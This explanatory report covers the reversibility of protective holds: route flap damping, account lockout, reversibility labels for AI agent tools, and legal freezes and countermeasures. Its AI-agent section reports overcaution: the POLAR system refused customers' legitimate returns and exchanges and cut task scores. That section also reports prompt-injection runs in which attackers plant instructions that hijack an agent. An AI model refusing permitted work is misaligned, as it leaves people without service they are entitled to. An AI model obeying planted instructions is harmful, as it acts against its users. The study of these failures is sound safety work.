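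Both studies come from Intertek, a consultancy that assesses this kind of damage for plant owners, and both publish only the lower end of its cost estimates. Costs also vary widely between plants of the same type. Still, owners who ignore these costs can far exceed the number of starts their machines were designed for. NREL, the American renewable energy laboratory that commissioned the 2012 study, describes a coal plant whose units were designed to start cold only a few times a year. Over their lifetimes, the units had averaged 1,760 starts each, including 523 cold starts. The managers knew that this caused wear but did not work out what it cost.

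### An automatic suspension rule for the internet

Since the 1990s, the internet has used an automatic defence that keeps a running score. The internet has more than 70,000 networks. Each sends its neighbours routes to the addresses it can reach, and withdraws a route if the connection fails. A faulty link can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, which engineers call flapping. In the early 1990s, routers all over the world had to process every such change, and the load sometimes crashed them.

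Route flap damping tells a router to ignore an unstable route until it settles down. The machines at the other end keep running, but traffic through that router can no longer reach them by that route, so the effect is similar to isolation. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, set out the method as an internet standard. The router keeps a penalty score for each route:

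- Each withdrawal adds 1,000 points. A change to a route's details, such as the path it takes, adds 500.
- The score falls by half every 15 minutes, a period called the half-life.
- The router ignores the route once the score passes a suppression threshold, which is 2,000 by default on Cisco's routers and 3,000 on Juniper's.
- The router uses the route again when the score has fallen to 750, or after an hour at most.

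If the score is *P* when the route stops flapping, then *t* minutes later it is:

score = *P* × 2^(−*t*/15)

A router ignores a route with a score of 3,000 for half an hour, because the score halves every 15 minutes and the router uses the route again once the score has fallen to 750. A route that fails three times at two-minute intervals reaches a score of about 2,740, and a Cisco router ignores it for 28 minutes.

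Unlike a defence that treats each event separately, damping counts earlier failures, but their weight fades over time. If a route fails once every 15 minutes, its score after each failure rises from 1,000 to 1,500, then 1,750, and approaches 2,000 without passing it. A Cisco router with the default settings would therefore tolerate 96 failures a day indefinitely. The Palmgren–Miner sum, by contrast, never goes down. A score that fades is suitable for harm that heals between events, but it will miss slow, regular damage that does not heal.

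In practice, damping also suppressed working routes, which was a more serious fault. Mao, Govindan and colleagues found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that after a network withdrew a route once and announced it again, other networks could ignore the route for up to an hour. This could happen even under the settings operators recommended at the time, which were meant to leave a route alone until its fourth flap.

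This happens because distant routers can count a single failure as several changes. When a network withdraws a route, its neighbours try detours through one another before news arrives that those detours have failed too. They announce each detour to routers further away, which count each announcement as another change. Mao and colleagues work through an example with five interconnected networks. One withdraws its route, and a router outside the group receives news of three useless detours and then a withdrawal. Each detour adds 500 to the score and the withdrawal adds 1,000, making 2,500, less a little for the time that has passed. This exceeds Cisco's threshold, so when the real route returns, the router ignores it for at least another 15 minutes. The researchers confirmed that Cisco and Juniper routers did this in a laboratory test with four networks.

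In simulations, Pei, Massey and Zhang also found that damping had the intended effect only on routes that kept flapping. When a route flapped only a few times, the network took longer to settle than the design intended, so damping did the most unnecessary harm to the routes that least needed it.

Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, advised internet providers not to use damping and wrote that "the cure has become worse than the disease". They cited measurements in which one withdrawal had turned into 41 events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough to cope with most flapping. Mao and colleagues had proposed fixing damping by having it ignore the pattern of changes that detours produce, but Smith and Panigl report that neither providers nor manufacturers had adopted the fix.

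Some flapping remained a nuisance, however. Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping*, reported that 3% of routes caused 36% of all updates. They recommended bringing damping back with a threshold of at least 6,000. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, made similar advice an internet standard and suggested 12,000 for cautious operators. They based it on a week of measurements in 2010:

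| Suppression threshold | Routes suppressed during the week | Share of all routes | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spares 90% of the routes and keeps about 40% of the benefit. The standard also allows a test mode in which a router calculates the scores without suppressing anything. A firm could test a new defence the same way, by logging each hold it would have imposed and checking how many were mistakes.

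But the standard told manufacturers not to change their default settings, because a change could disrupt networks that relied on them. Gray, Mosig and colleagues later measured how many networks still used damping (*BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, 2020). They announced and withdrew test routes at regular intervals, then used the paths where the signal disappeared to infer which networks were suppressing it. At least 9.1% of the networks they measured used damping, most with the old defaults. The true share may be higher, because the method could not detect networks that damp only their own customers' routes.

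The 2020 study found that about 9% of networks still used damping with the old default settings, 18 years after Mao and colleagues showed that those defaults could cut off working routes. Randy Bush, who had worked on the study, repeated the figure on a mailing list in March 2026 when another engineer wrote that almost nobody uses damping, though by then it may have been out of date. The initial settings of an automatic defence are therefore likely to stay in place long after someone finds a fault in them.

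### Provoking the defence

An attacker can also trigger a defence on purpose. According to Pelsser and colleagues, it is well known that an attacker can fake flapping to make other networks suppress the victim's routes. The attacker doesn't have to damage the victim's equipment, because the other networks' protective mechanism cuts the victim off. Higher thresholds make this slightly harder but don't prevent it.

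A more familiar example is account lockout. Many services temporarily lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop an attacker from guessing the password. Anyone who knows the account's name can then lock its owner out by entering wrong passwords. Each lock is short and reversible, but the attacker can start another as soon as it ends. If a lock lasts 15 minutes and takes five wrong passwords to trigger, fewer than 500 wrong passwords will keep the owner out for a day.

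NIST's current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63B-4 (2025), are meant to balance these risks. They require services to allow no more than 100 failed attempts in a row on one account, which is far more than many services permit. That limit is still fairly safe for a random six-digit code, because the chance of guessing one in 100 attempts is only one in 10,000. To make it harder for an attacker to lock out the owner, the guidelines suggest that services ask for evidence that the visitor is not a bot, check whether a login fits the owner's usual behaviour, or make the wait after each failure longer as the limit approaches.

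The last of these is a form of throttling. If the wait applies to the whole account, it delays the owner as well as the attacker. It works better if the service can tell them apart, for example because the owner is using a device it recognizes.

The retailer has the same problem if an attacker learns what makes its defence isolate the order server. The attacker can trigger the alarm again after each release, so an automatic four-hour expiry limits each hold but not the total time the server is isolated, unless the rule also limits the number of holds. A faulty alarm can also cause repeated holds without an attacker, as when AWS's load balancers kept removing healthy machines and putting them back.

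Making the defence less sensitive after several false alarms reduces the harm from provocation, but it also lets an attacker switch the defence off by setting off enough false alarms before attacking. If the sensitivity stays the same, the attacker can keep triggering holds on the server. Repeated alarms on the same server are therefore a good reason to call a person, even if each hold would be harmless alone. A person can find out what is causing the alarms, which changing the length of the hold would not do.

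### Wear, backlogs and lost customers

How a defence should count its holds depends on whether damage heals between them. Physical wear lasts until someone replaces the part, so stops from years ago still count. The Palmgren–Miner sum is a reasonable model of this wear if no cautious model is available. The power station studies give an idea of the cost.

A backlog shrinks between holds but may not clear before the next hold starts. Suppose the order agent has 25% spare capacity, so it needs four hours to catch up after a one-hour hold. If the defence isolates the server for one hour in every five, the agent just clears its backlog each time. If the server is isolated for one hour in every four, the agent has only three hours to catch up. It works off 45 minutes' worth of orders and still has 15 minutes' worth left when the next hold begins.

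After a week of this, the defence has imposed 42 one-hour holds, and the backlog has grown to ten and a half hours' worth of orders. Clearing it would take 42 hours even if there were no more holds.

The backlog keeps growing if the server is on hold for more than *s* / (1 + *s*) of the time, the same fraction as in the earlier backlog formula, where *s* is the agent's spare capacity. Here that limit is 20%, however long each hold lasts. A five-minute hold every 20 minutes and a one-hour hold every four hours both take up 25% of the time, so the backlog grows in either case. Programs that resend their requests would lower the limit.

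A fading score like the one in route flap damping fits better here than a permanent sum, because a backlog clears if the holds stop. But a backlog shrinks by about the same amount each hour, whereas a damping score halves every 15 minutes. A defence could avoid this mismatch by measuring the length of the queue before it starts another hold.

Customers and business partners can also leave for good. Suppose each hold drives away 0.5% of the retailer's remaining customers, an invented figure. One hold would be hard to notice in the sales figures. After *k* holds, the share of customers left is 0.995 to the power *k*, so after 100 holds the firm would have lost 39% of its customers, and releasing the server would not bring them back.

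There is much less evidence that repeated pauses drive customers away than that they cause wear or backlogs. The power station studies count repairs and breakdowns, and the routing studies count suppressed routes and updates, but neither group counts customers who gave up. The surveys of Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers cover one long stop. Many network operators did turn damping off after it had suppressed working routes, but they were giving up a defence rather than a supplier, and experts had advised them to do so.

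The 0.5% is also unlikely to stay constant. It could fall as the least patient customers leave, or rise as the others lose patience. If a retailer tried to measure it by comparing customers who met one hold with those who met several, repeated holds could look harmless or even beneficial. This is because regular customers visit more often, so they meet more holds, and they are also more likely to come back.

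## Can actions be sorted into reversible and irreversible before they are taken?

Whether a hold does lasting harm depends on its length, its timing, the processes that rely on the held system and the number of earlier holds. A defence that has to respond within seconds has little time to work all this out, but it can look up a reversibility class, a label assigned in advance to each kind of action. Several groups have tried to label real actions this way, mostly those of AI agents.

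### Labelling 536 tools

AI agents act through tools, programs that each do one job, such as editing a file or sending a message. Many agents find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs that offer tools this way are called MCP servers. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, using classes that run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They put 333 tools in R0. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1, the class in which an agent may make a change and report it afterwards.

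The same tool can do very different things depending on its instructions, so each label starts from the tool's broadest effect. The label drops to a lower class only if the request matches a narrow form that someone has approved. A database query doesn't qualify just because it begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, since it can also run functions that change data. The software assigns any tool it doesn't recognise to class R4.

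It applied these rules as expected in all 738 checks. But the expected answers came from the rules, so the checks can't show whether the labels are right. To assess the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including every tool in R1 and R2, and rated all but two.

| Original label | Tools rated | Same rating | Rated higher | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
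| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The ratings mostly agree at the two ends of the scale, where 58 of 68 labels stayed the same, but only 17 of 80 did in the three middle classes. The most serious disagreement is over R1, because only that label allows an agent to change something without asking. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a class that requires approval or a pre-approved budget.

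Some of the differences came from assumptions that the definitions leave open, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change. Others may be mistakes. Sufi is a coauthor of the paper, and an AI system proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, which Sufi then approved in batches. The AI got at least one wrong, putting a browser search tool in R0 and overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. AI had also helped to draft the original labels, and a planned comparison between three people did not take place. The 50.7% match therefore doesn't measure accuracy, and one reviewer can't show whether independent people would agree.

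### Labels that tools supply themselves

Labelling tools by hand is slow, so it would help if developers labelled their own tools. MCP has four optional hints for this, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), software should not trust these hints unless they come from a trusted server. If a developer leaves them out, the default is to assume that the tool makes destructive changes and reaches the outside world.

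Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could find comparable evidence. The converted hint differed from their label for 118 tools, or 24.5%. For 61 of these, the difference changed whether an agent would need approval. Of those 61, 20 would need approval only under the label and 41 only under the hint.

Tools that change nothing inflate these figures. Among the 178 tools outside R0, the two methods agreed on only 83. The hints also cannot express compensation, so none of them leads to R2.

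Many developers supply no hints at all. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found no hints on 26% of 98,291 tools that agents can use over the internet. One publisher accounts for 45% of all the tools they examined, and excluding it raises the share without hints to 47%. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a sample of servers that people install on their own computers. Waghmare and Sufi's conversion would class every tool without hints as R4, so an agent would have to ask before using most of the tools in Afsar's sample, including those that only read.

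Automated code analysis can't yet reliably identify destructive tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports a check of 40 code repositories in which two people identified 319 destructive tools. The program under test flagged 54 of them. It missed 131 entirely, often because developers had registered them in unusual ways, and found the other 134 but didn't recognise them as destructive.

*L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, uses a tool's permissions rather than its developer's claims to determine how far the tool's effects can be undone. If a tool has several permissions, the least reversible one sets the rating. Developers may rate a tool as harder to undo than its permissions imply, but the system will not start if they rate it as easier. The design also has a separate class for actions whose effects may already be visible outside the system, even though the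 agent's own state can be restored. Isolating the order server seems to belong in this class.

### The same action in different circumstances

Zhai and colleagues treat a task's reversibility as a structural property, fixed by the tools the task uses and known before it begins. Waghmare and Sufi found evidence against this in recovery experiments, in which they carried out actions, tried to undo them and compared the results with the actions' reversibility labels. Whether an action could be undone sometimes depended on things that a list of tools doesn't include.

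One group of tests used Git, a program that developers use to track changes to their files. A developer saves a set of changes as a "commit". Waghmare and Sufi had labelled this action R1 because a standard command, the soft reset, undoes it. The command worked after an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files but not the markers that record an unfinished merge.

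The command was more harmful when a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, because it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. A safer version first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest. It was not, so this version changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

Restoring an earlier state can itself destroy work. In the file test described earlier, restoring a saved copy erased a second writer's paragraph. In a database, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but lost the colleague's row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery. *Reflections on Undo*, a paper from the 1990s, pointed out that in shared work,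 other people may act between a mistake and the decision to undo it.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab:

| Text in the closed tab | Opening the page again | Restoring the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Restoring the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsaved, in a plain text box | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Unsaved, in an editor with formatting | Lost | Lost | Lost |
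| Saved by the page after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Saved by the page after the first edit only | First edit recovered | Recovered | First edit recovered |

The browsers may have differed partly because the researchers tested Safari in its normal desktop window and the other two without a window. Even within one browser, closing a tab can be harmless or can destroy an hour's writing. Waghmare and Sufi labelled closing a tab R3, and Sufi later rated it R4. Both ratings are too strict for a page that saves every change.

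In each of these cases, someone who knew the circumstances could have classified the action correctly beforehand, because its class depended on the situation rather than the tool. Later events are harder to allow for. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a firm that sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. Withdrawing the offer does not reverse the supplier's decision, and they conclude that the only general protection is to control who can see an action before it is final. A retailer whose shop stops responding can't use this protection, because its customers can see the outage.

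### Do labels reduce the number of questions?

A practical reason to label actions is to save people from approving harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often different rules would have made an agent stop and ask for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from two public tests, one in which agents handle customer service and another in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads.

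In the 1,209 runs without an attack, a simple rule of asking before every change would have produced 1,895 questions, and the full labelling system would have produced 1,904. Under that system, once the agent has read data, any action that could send information out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, the system's total fell to 1,891, four fewer than under the simple rule. Labelling avoids a question only when a change counts as restorable, and few of the changes in these tasks did.

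The rule about earlier actions was more useful against attacks. In 29 of the attacked runs, the researchers could link the attacker's success to a particular action. The full system would have stopped to ask before all 29 of those actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But it would have stopped before the extra 11 only because it treated reading a web page as a possible way to leak data.

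An agent can also make a change restorable by saving a copy first. Of 59 cases in which an agent added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for this, and the saved copy restored the file every time. However, 14 of those 15 cases came from runs that an attacker was trying to hijack, and only one came from ordinary work. If agents didn't have to ask a person about restorable changes, nobody would have been asked to look at the files in those 14 attacked runs.

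All these figures come from recordings, and a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next. The study also doesn't measure whether people would have made good decisions when asked.

### Searching for a way back

Another approach is to work out a way to undo each action just before the agent takes it. Kang and colleagues built *POLAR*, mentioned earlier for its weakest-step score, to do this for customer service agents. It works in four stages:

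1. An expert writes down how each tool's effects can be undone, for example by another tool that reverses it exactly, by the same tool under certain conditions, or by a tool that compensates at some loss.
2. Before the agent makes a change, the program reads the current records and searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it.
3. It scores each step. An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in it, and a compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*). With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, for example, the score is 0.855.
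4. It refuses the change if it finds no complete sequence, or if the lowest-scoring step is below 0.80.

This accounts for more than a fixed label does, because the second stage uses the current records. A condition could include a deadline, such as the last hour a customer can change a booking. But the program doesn't simulate the change or test the undo sequence, so a high score is only a prediction that recovery would work.

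The scores are also coarse. The 979 undo plans that *POLAR* accepted had only four different scores (1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810), which are in effect four labels whose values come from numbers an expert chose. Small changes in the threshold can therefore have large effects. In one set of logged decisions about airline bookings, 36.6% had at least one option that scored 0.80 or more, but only 17.6% had one that scored 0.85 or more.

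Kang and colleagues tested *POLAR* with six AI models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points for four models but fell for the two strongest. On retail tasks, the score of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. *POLAR* had often refused returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the firm, even though customers legitimately ask for them.

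Refusing nearly every change may work just as well. One variant allowed only exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so the program blocked almost every change. The average score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a benefit over blanket refusal. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm, so their tests don't show whether *POLAR* makes agents safer.

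### The case for labels and the case against

Looking up a label takes almost no time and doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, which an attacker might manipulate. People can also inspect and correct the label. Waghmare and Sufi recorded why they considered a Git commit restorable, so they could test that reason and find the case where it fails. An overall risk score from a language model would have given them much less to check.

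Labels may also be good enough for decisions where a mistake would do little harm. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, bases how closely to monitor an agent on the reversibility of its actions, their stakes, and the freedom its design gives it, such as whether it can choose its own tools. The report's examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions, messages and overwriting data. Its examples of reversible ones include working in a test environment and using outside services "with conditional reversibility".

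Waghmare and Sufi would class some of these actions differently, since a payment may be refundable and a saved copy can restore an overwritten file. A label that is too strict makes the firm pay for some unnecessary monitoring, but if a machine relies on a label that is too lenient to act without approval, it can cause the damage the label was meant to prevent.

Defaulting to caution is more useful for ordinary agents than for defences. When a shopping agent meets an unknown tool and stops to ask, the user usually loses only time. A defence that stops to ask may leave an attacker connected and able to reach other machines. Treating isolation as irreversible until someone proves otherwise therefore reduces the risk of lasting harm from the isolation but increases the risk that the attack spreads.

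A label can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers and found that 51.1% had changed what they advertise. In 40.6% of cases, a server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. The public registry doesn't record the definitions of individual tools, so it wouldn't show changes to them.

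Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 11.9% of registry entries change within 30 days. Most servers hardly ever change, and Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its digital fingerprint changes. That would catch new text, but a tool's behavior or the systems around it can change while the description stays the same. If a retailer moves its order agent onto a server that used to be a spare, the command that isolates the server is the same, but using it now stops the shop.

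A single scale from reversible to irreversible also leaves out properties that matter for recovery. Trofimov and Novikov point out that additions to a counter can be made in any order, but repeating one by mistake makes the total wrong. They also note that deleting a record is safe to repeat but not to reorder with other changes. Someone resuming a paused agent needs to know which of its last actions are safe to repeat, and the R classes don't include this information.

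Waghmare and Sufi's classification also leaves out duration, so a short hold and a long one get the same class. The records have an optional field for how long an action can still be undone, and anyone who relies on a saved copy has to state how long it will last. But Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when a saved copy or an undo period expires, so their experiments don't cover the time limits that determine whether a paused server can recover.

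### What a label for "isolate" would need to contain

If isolation has to have a single class, Waghmare and Sufi's choice of R3 is defensible, because the class has to cover the worst case. But this gives isolating an idle server for a minute the same class as isolating a busy one for a week. They acknowledge that R3 combines actions that need a person's help to undo with anything that affects access or availability.

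A yes-or-no label is no better, because the answer depends on what counts as the earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a proposed security scheme for AI agents, calls an action reversible only if the software that runs the agent can restore the earlier state by itself. Isolating the shop's server meets this definition if the state is just the server's network settings, but not if it includes the shop's customers, since the software can't bring back those who left.

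A more useful label would apply to a particular hold on a particular system. For the order server, it might contain the following, with details invented where earlier examples don't supply them:

| What the label records | Order server, Saturday 02:00 |
|---|---|
| Whose losses count | The retailer's, including lost business |
| Maximum length | Four hours, followed by automatic release |
| Next time limit | The agent's permission lapses at 10:00 |
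| Means of release | A timer, or the security team's console |
| State of unfinished work | One payment request awaiting a reply |
| Dependent processes | The website, the warehouse and two suppliers |
| Recent holds | None in the past week |
| Greatest expected cost | $4,500 |

With this information, the hold fits the definition of R2, because compensation can reach a result the retailer accepts and the cost has a limit, like the budgets Canonaco and colleagues calculate. The retailer could then approve that budget in advance and let the defence act alone. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme lets a firm lower an action's class in this way if it records the reason, unless the action discloses information.

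Different details would change the hold's class. If a manager has to approve a new permission, the hold moves to R3 once it continues past 10:00, because recovery then needs another person. Without an automatic release, it is R3 from the start. If the label covers customers' losses as well as the retailer's, the hold may be R4.

Several of these entries are unknown until the alarm goes off. A label written weeks earlier can only be based on the guaranteed minimum of eight hours before the order agent's permission lapses, but a defence that looks up the last renewal can use the actual time left. If alarms come at random times, this gives a reviewer two more hours on average.

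The Model Context Protocol group responsible for tool hints lists as an open question whether the hints should be able to change from one call to the next. It has also drafted a proposal for "preflight checks", which would let software get information about a particular action before taking it. A defence could use such a check to read the length of the order queue and the time of the last renewal. But if a sale starts at 03:00 and orders double, the greatest expected cost recorded at 02:00 will be too low, so the defence would have to recalculate that cost during the hold.

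## How have courts and treaties separated temporary measures from permanent ones?

Law has the longest record of trying to settle when a hold has stopped being temporary, which recalculating its cost every hour does not do. Governments freeze bank accounts, suspend treaties and stop owners from building on their land, and judges often accept such measures because they are temporary. When a measure has lasted for years, a judge may have to decide whether it is still temporary.

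### Countermeasures between states

If one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may respond with a countermeasure, a step that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement or freezing the other state's money. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them as the main guide to the rules that bind all states by custom.

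Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to induce a wrongdoing state to meet its obligations, and only by not performing, "for the time being", obligations it owes that state. The state taking countermeasures must also do so, "as far as possible", in a way that lets it resume those obligations later.

The commission explained this qualifier in its commentary, which appears with later court decisions in *Countermeasures*. The duty to choose reversible measures "is not absolute", because a state cannot always undo every effect. For example, if a state withholds advance notice of an activity, giving notice afterwards is useless. But a state that inflicts irreparable damage on the wrongdoer may be punishing it, which the articles do not allow. A state that can choose between several lawful and effective countermeasures should pick one that lets it resume performing its obligations.

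The requirement of reversibility applies mainly to the legal relationship. The commission wrote that countermeasures must be as far as possible reversible in terms of "future legal relations between the two States". Two governments can bring a suspended trade agreement back into force even if the exporters who relied on it have closed. The commission accepted in its commentary that companies may lose business or "even go bankrupt", and that such side effects "cannot be entirely avoided". By this standard, isolating the order server would be reversible as long as the retailer's contracts survived, whatever happened to its customers.

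A countermeasure may harm outsiders' interests but may not override their rights. When an American company, Corn Products International, brought a case against Mexico over a tax, Mexico defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal decided in 2008 that investors had rights of their own under the North American trade agreement, so Mexico could not use a dispute with their government as an excuse for violating those rights. In the retailer's case, a customer who had paid for next-day delivery would have a right to it, while one who only hoped to place an order would have just an interest.

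A state that takes a countermeasure against a state that has done nothing wrong is responsible for its own breach, even if its mistake was understandable. The commission therefore relied on this responsibility, as well as on reversibility, to deal with mistaken countermeasures.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, considered a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of the project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. The court held that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore not a lawful countermeasure. It also said, without qualification, that a countermeasure must be "reversible", but found no need to decide whether the diversion met that condition. It thus left open whether being able to send the water back makes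 a diversion reversible, despite what happens downstream in the meantime.

### Countermeasures against computers

*Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) applies these rules to computer attacks. In 2022, ransomware shut down Costa Rica's tax and customs systems and cut doctors off from patients' records. If another state was responsible for the attack, or for failing to stop it, Costa Rica could have responded by disabling the servers the attackers were using.

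According to Dias, a state has to prefer a measure with reversible effects only if it has one that would work, and it does not have to choose the most reversible one. Suppose a state could stop an attack by blocking a foreign server's traffic, suspending the server or wiping its disks. If blocking works as well as wiping, the state must not wipe the disks, but it may suspend the server even if blocking would be slightly easier to undo.

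The word "effective" can be read broadly. Dias notes that hard-to-reverse measures can put more pressure on the wrongdoer and may therefore work better. A government could argue that only wiping the disks would have stopped the attack, and few outsiders would have the evidence to contradict it.

Some lawyers argue that a state can never confiscate another state's assets as a countermeasure, because the loss is final. Dias expects similar objections to cyber operations that permanently destroy property, and replies that Article 49 does not require complete reversibility. A government can also return seized goods or repay the money. But Dias advises caution, because irreversible measures are less likely to restore the earlier relationship and can easily amount to punishment.

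The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* accepts cyber countermeasures if they are temporary, proportionate and "as far as possible, reversible". The paper repeats the commission's qualifier without explaining how it applies to a computer network. Governments have also disagreed about which conditions are binding. While the commission was drafting the articles, the United States called the conditions other than necessity and proportionality "far from clear".

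A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for an attack, but tracing an attack can also take longer than the attack itself. Finland has suggested that a state might sometimes be able to identify the attacker only afterwards. Dias sympathises with the concern but insists that a state must know who is responsible before it acts. A program that has traced an attack only to a rented server has not identified the responsible state.

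None of these rules governs a retailer that isolates its own server, since the retailer breaks no obligation to a foreign state. But they show that when experts tried to write reversibility into a rule, they added a qualifier that leaves whoever applies the rule to judge which of the available measures would work.

### A freeze that lasted eleven years

On 17 October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, as an associate of Osama bin Laden's network, and the European Union froze his funds. EU judges regarded such a freeze as a temporary precaution. It restricted what owners could do with their property but, unlike confiscation, did not end their ownership.

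In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the freeze on Kadi's funds because the EU had violated his rights, but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct the faults. The European Commission sent Kadi the UN committee's summary of reasons, invited his comments and froze his funds again before the three months were up.

Kadi challenged the new freeze at the General Court and won in September 2010. The court found that the Commission had respected his right to defend himself only "in the most formal and superficial sense" (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds*, 2010). The Commission had taken no proper account of his comments and had shown him none of the evidence. The court also held that the freeze unjustifiably restricted his property, partly because of how long it had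 lasted.

The judges then questioned whether the freeze on Mr. Kadi's assets was still a precaution. Van Ginkel's *Kadi-Judgement Revisited* (2011) quotes them as writing that ten years is a substantial period "in the scale of a human life". They put the freeze's length at nearly ten years, though just under nine had passed since the listing. It now seemed to them an open question whether the freeze was preventive or punitive, protective or confiscatory. Brick Court Chambers' *Mr. Kadi wins second challenge to European asset freezing regulation* (2010) points out that this cast doubt on the higher court's view of freezes as temporary and precautionary.

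The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought the General Court was wrong to raise the question, because prevention may have to last as long as the threat does. A network defender could make the same argument for keeping a server isolated while a stolen password might still be in use.

In July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals, although it found legal errors in the General Court's reasoning. It continued to call such measures preventive and did not say that the freeze had become confiscation, but it treated the length of the freeze as one reason why judges must check the grounds for it properly. One detailed and well-supported reason would have been enough to keep Kadi on the list. Of the five reasons given, the Court found one too vague, and the EU authorities had not supported the other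 four well enough to justify a freeze in 2008.

One of those reasons was that in 1992 Kadi had hired a man with alleged links to bin Laden. The Court of Justice accepted that this might have justified listing him in 2002, but held that it was too old to justify, by itself, keeping him on the list after 2008. In effect, the court did not reclassify the freeze, but required better reasons for it as time passed.

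Winning in court did not release Kadi's money either. When the General Court annuls an EU regulation, the annulment takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or the appeal has failed. The freeze ended in October 2012, nine months before the final judgment, because the UN committee removed Kadi from its list and the EU followed. The Court of Justice explained that the law treats an annulled measure as if it had never existed, which can help restore a person's reputation. Annulment could not give Kadi back the eleven years in which he might have used the money.

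### Thirty-two months without building

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about land. Construction around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, was causing soil and nutrients to wash into its unusually clear water. From August 1981 to April 1984, the regional planning agency banned nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it worked out a long-term plan. People who had bought plots for a house could do almost nothing with them for 32 months.

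The US Constitution requires the government to pay an owner whose property it takes. In 1992, the Supreme Court held in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* that a rule permanently removing all economic use of land is normally a taking, without weighing other interests. The Tahoe owners argued that the same rule should apply to a temporary ban on all use, because in their view the agency had taken the whole of those 32 months.

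In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a temporary ban on development does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, even if it bars all economic use of the land while it lasts. The majority refused to treat a period of time as a separate piece of property. They reasoned that land regains its value when a ban ends, so a temporary ban reduces the property's value without destroying it. Courts should therefore weigh each case on its facts, including the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The length of the ban is one important factor among several.

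A simple calculation shows why length alone gives no obvious dividing line. Suppose a plot gives its owner the same benefit every year forever, and discount later benefits at 5% a year, an invented rate. A ban of *t* years then removes this share of the plot's value:

loss = 1 − 1.05^(−*t*)

A 32-month ban costs the owner about 12% of the value, and an 11-year ban about 42%. The loss passes half after a little more than 14 years. It grows with the length of the ban without a sudden jump, so it is a slope in the terms used earlier for smelters and tourniquets. Only a permanent ban removes all the value.

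The majority considered setting a time limit and decided against it. They suggested courts should be especially sceptical of a ban lasting more than a year, but thought legislatures were better placed to write a general rule, as those in several states had already done. They also worried that if every delay required payment, planners would rush their decisions.

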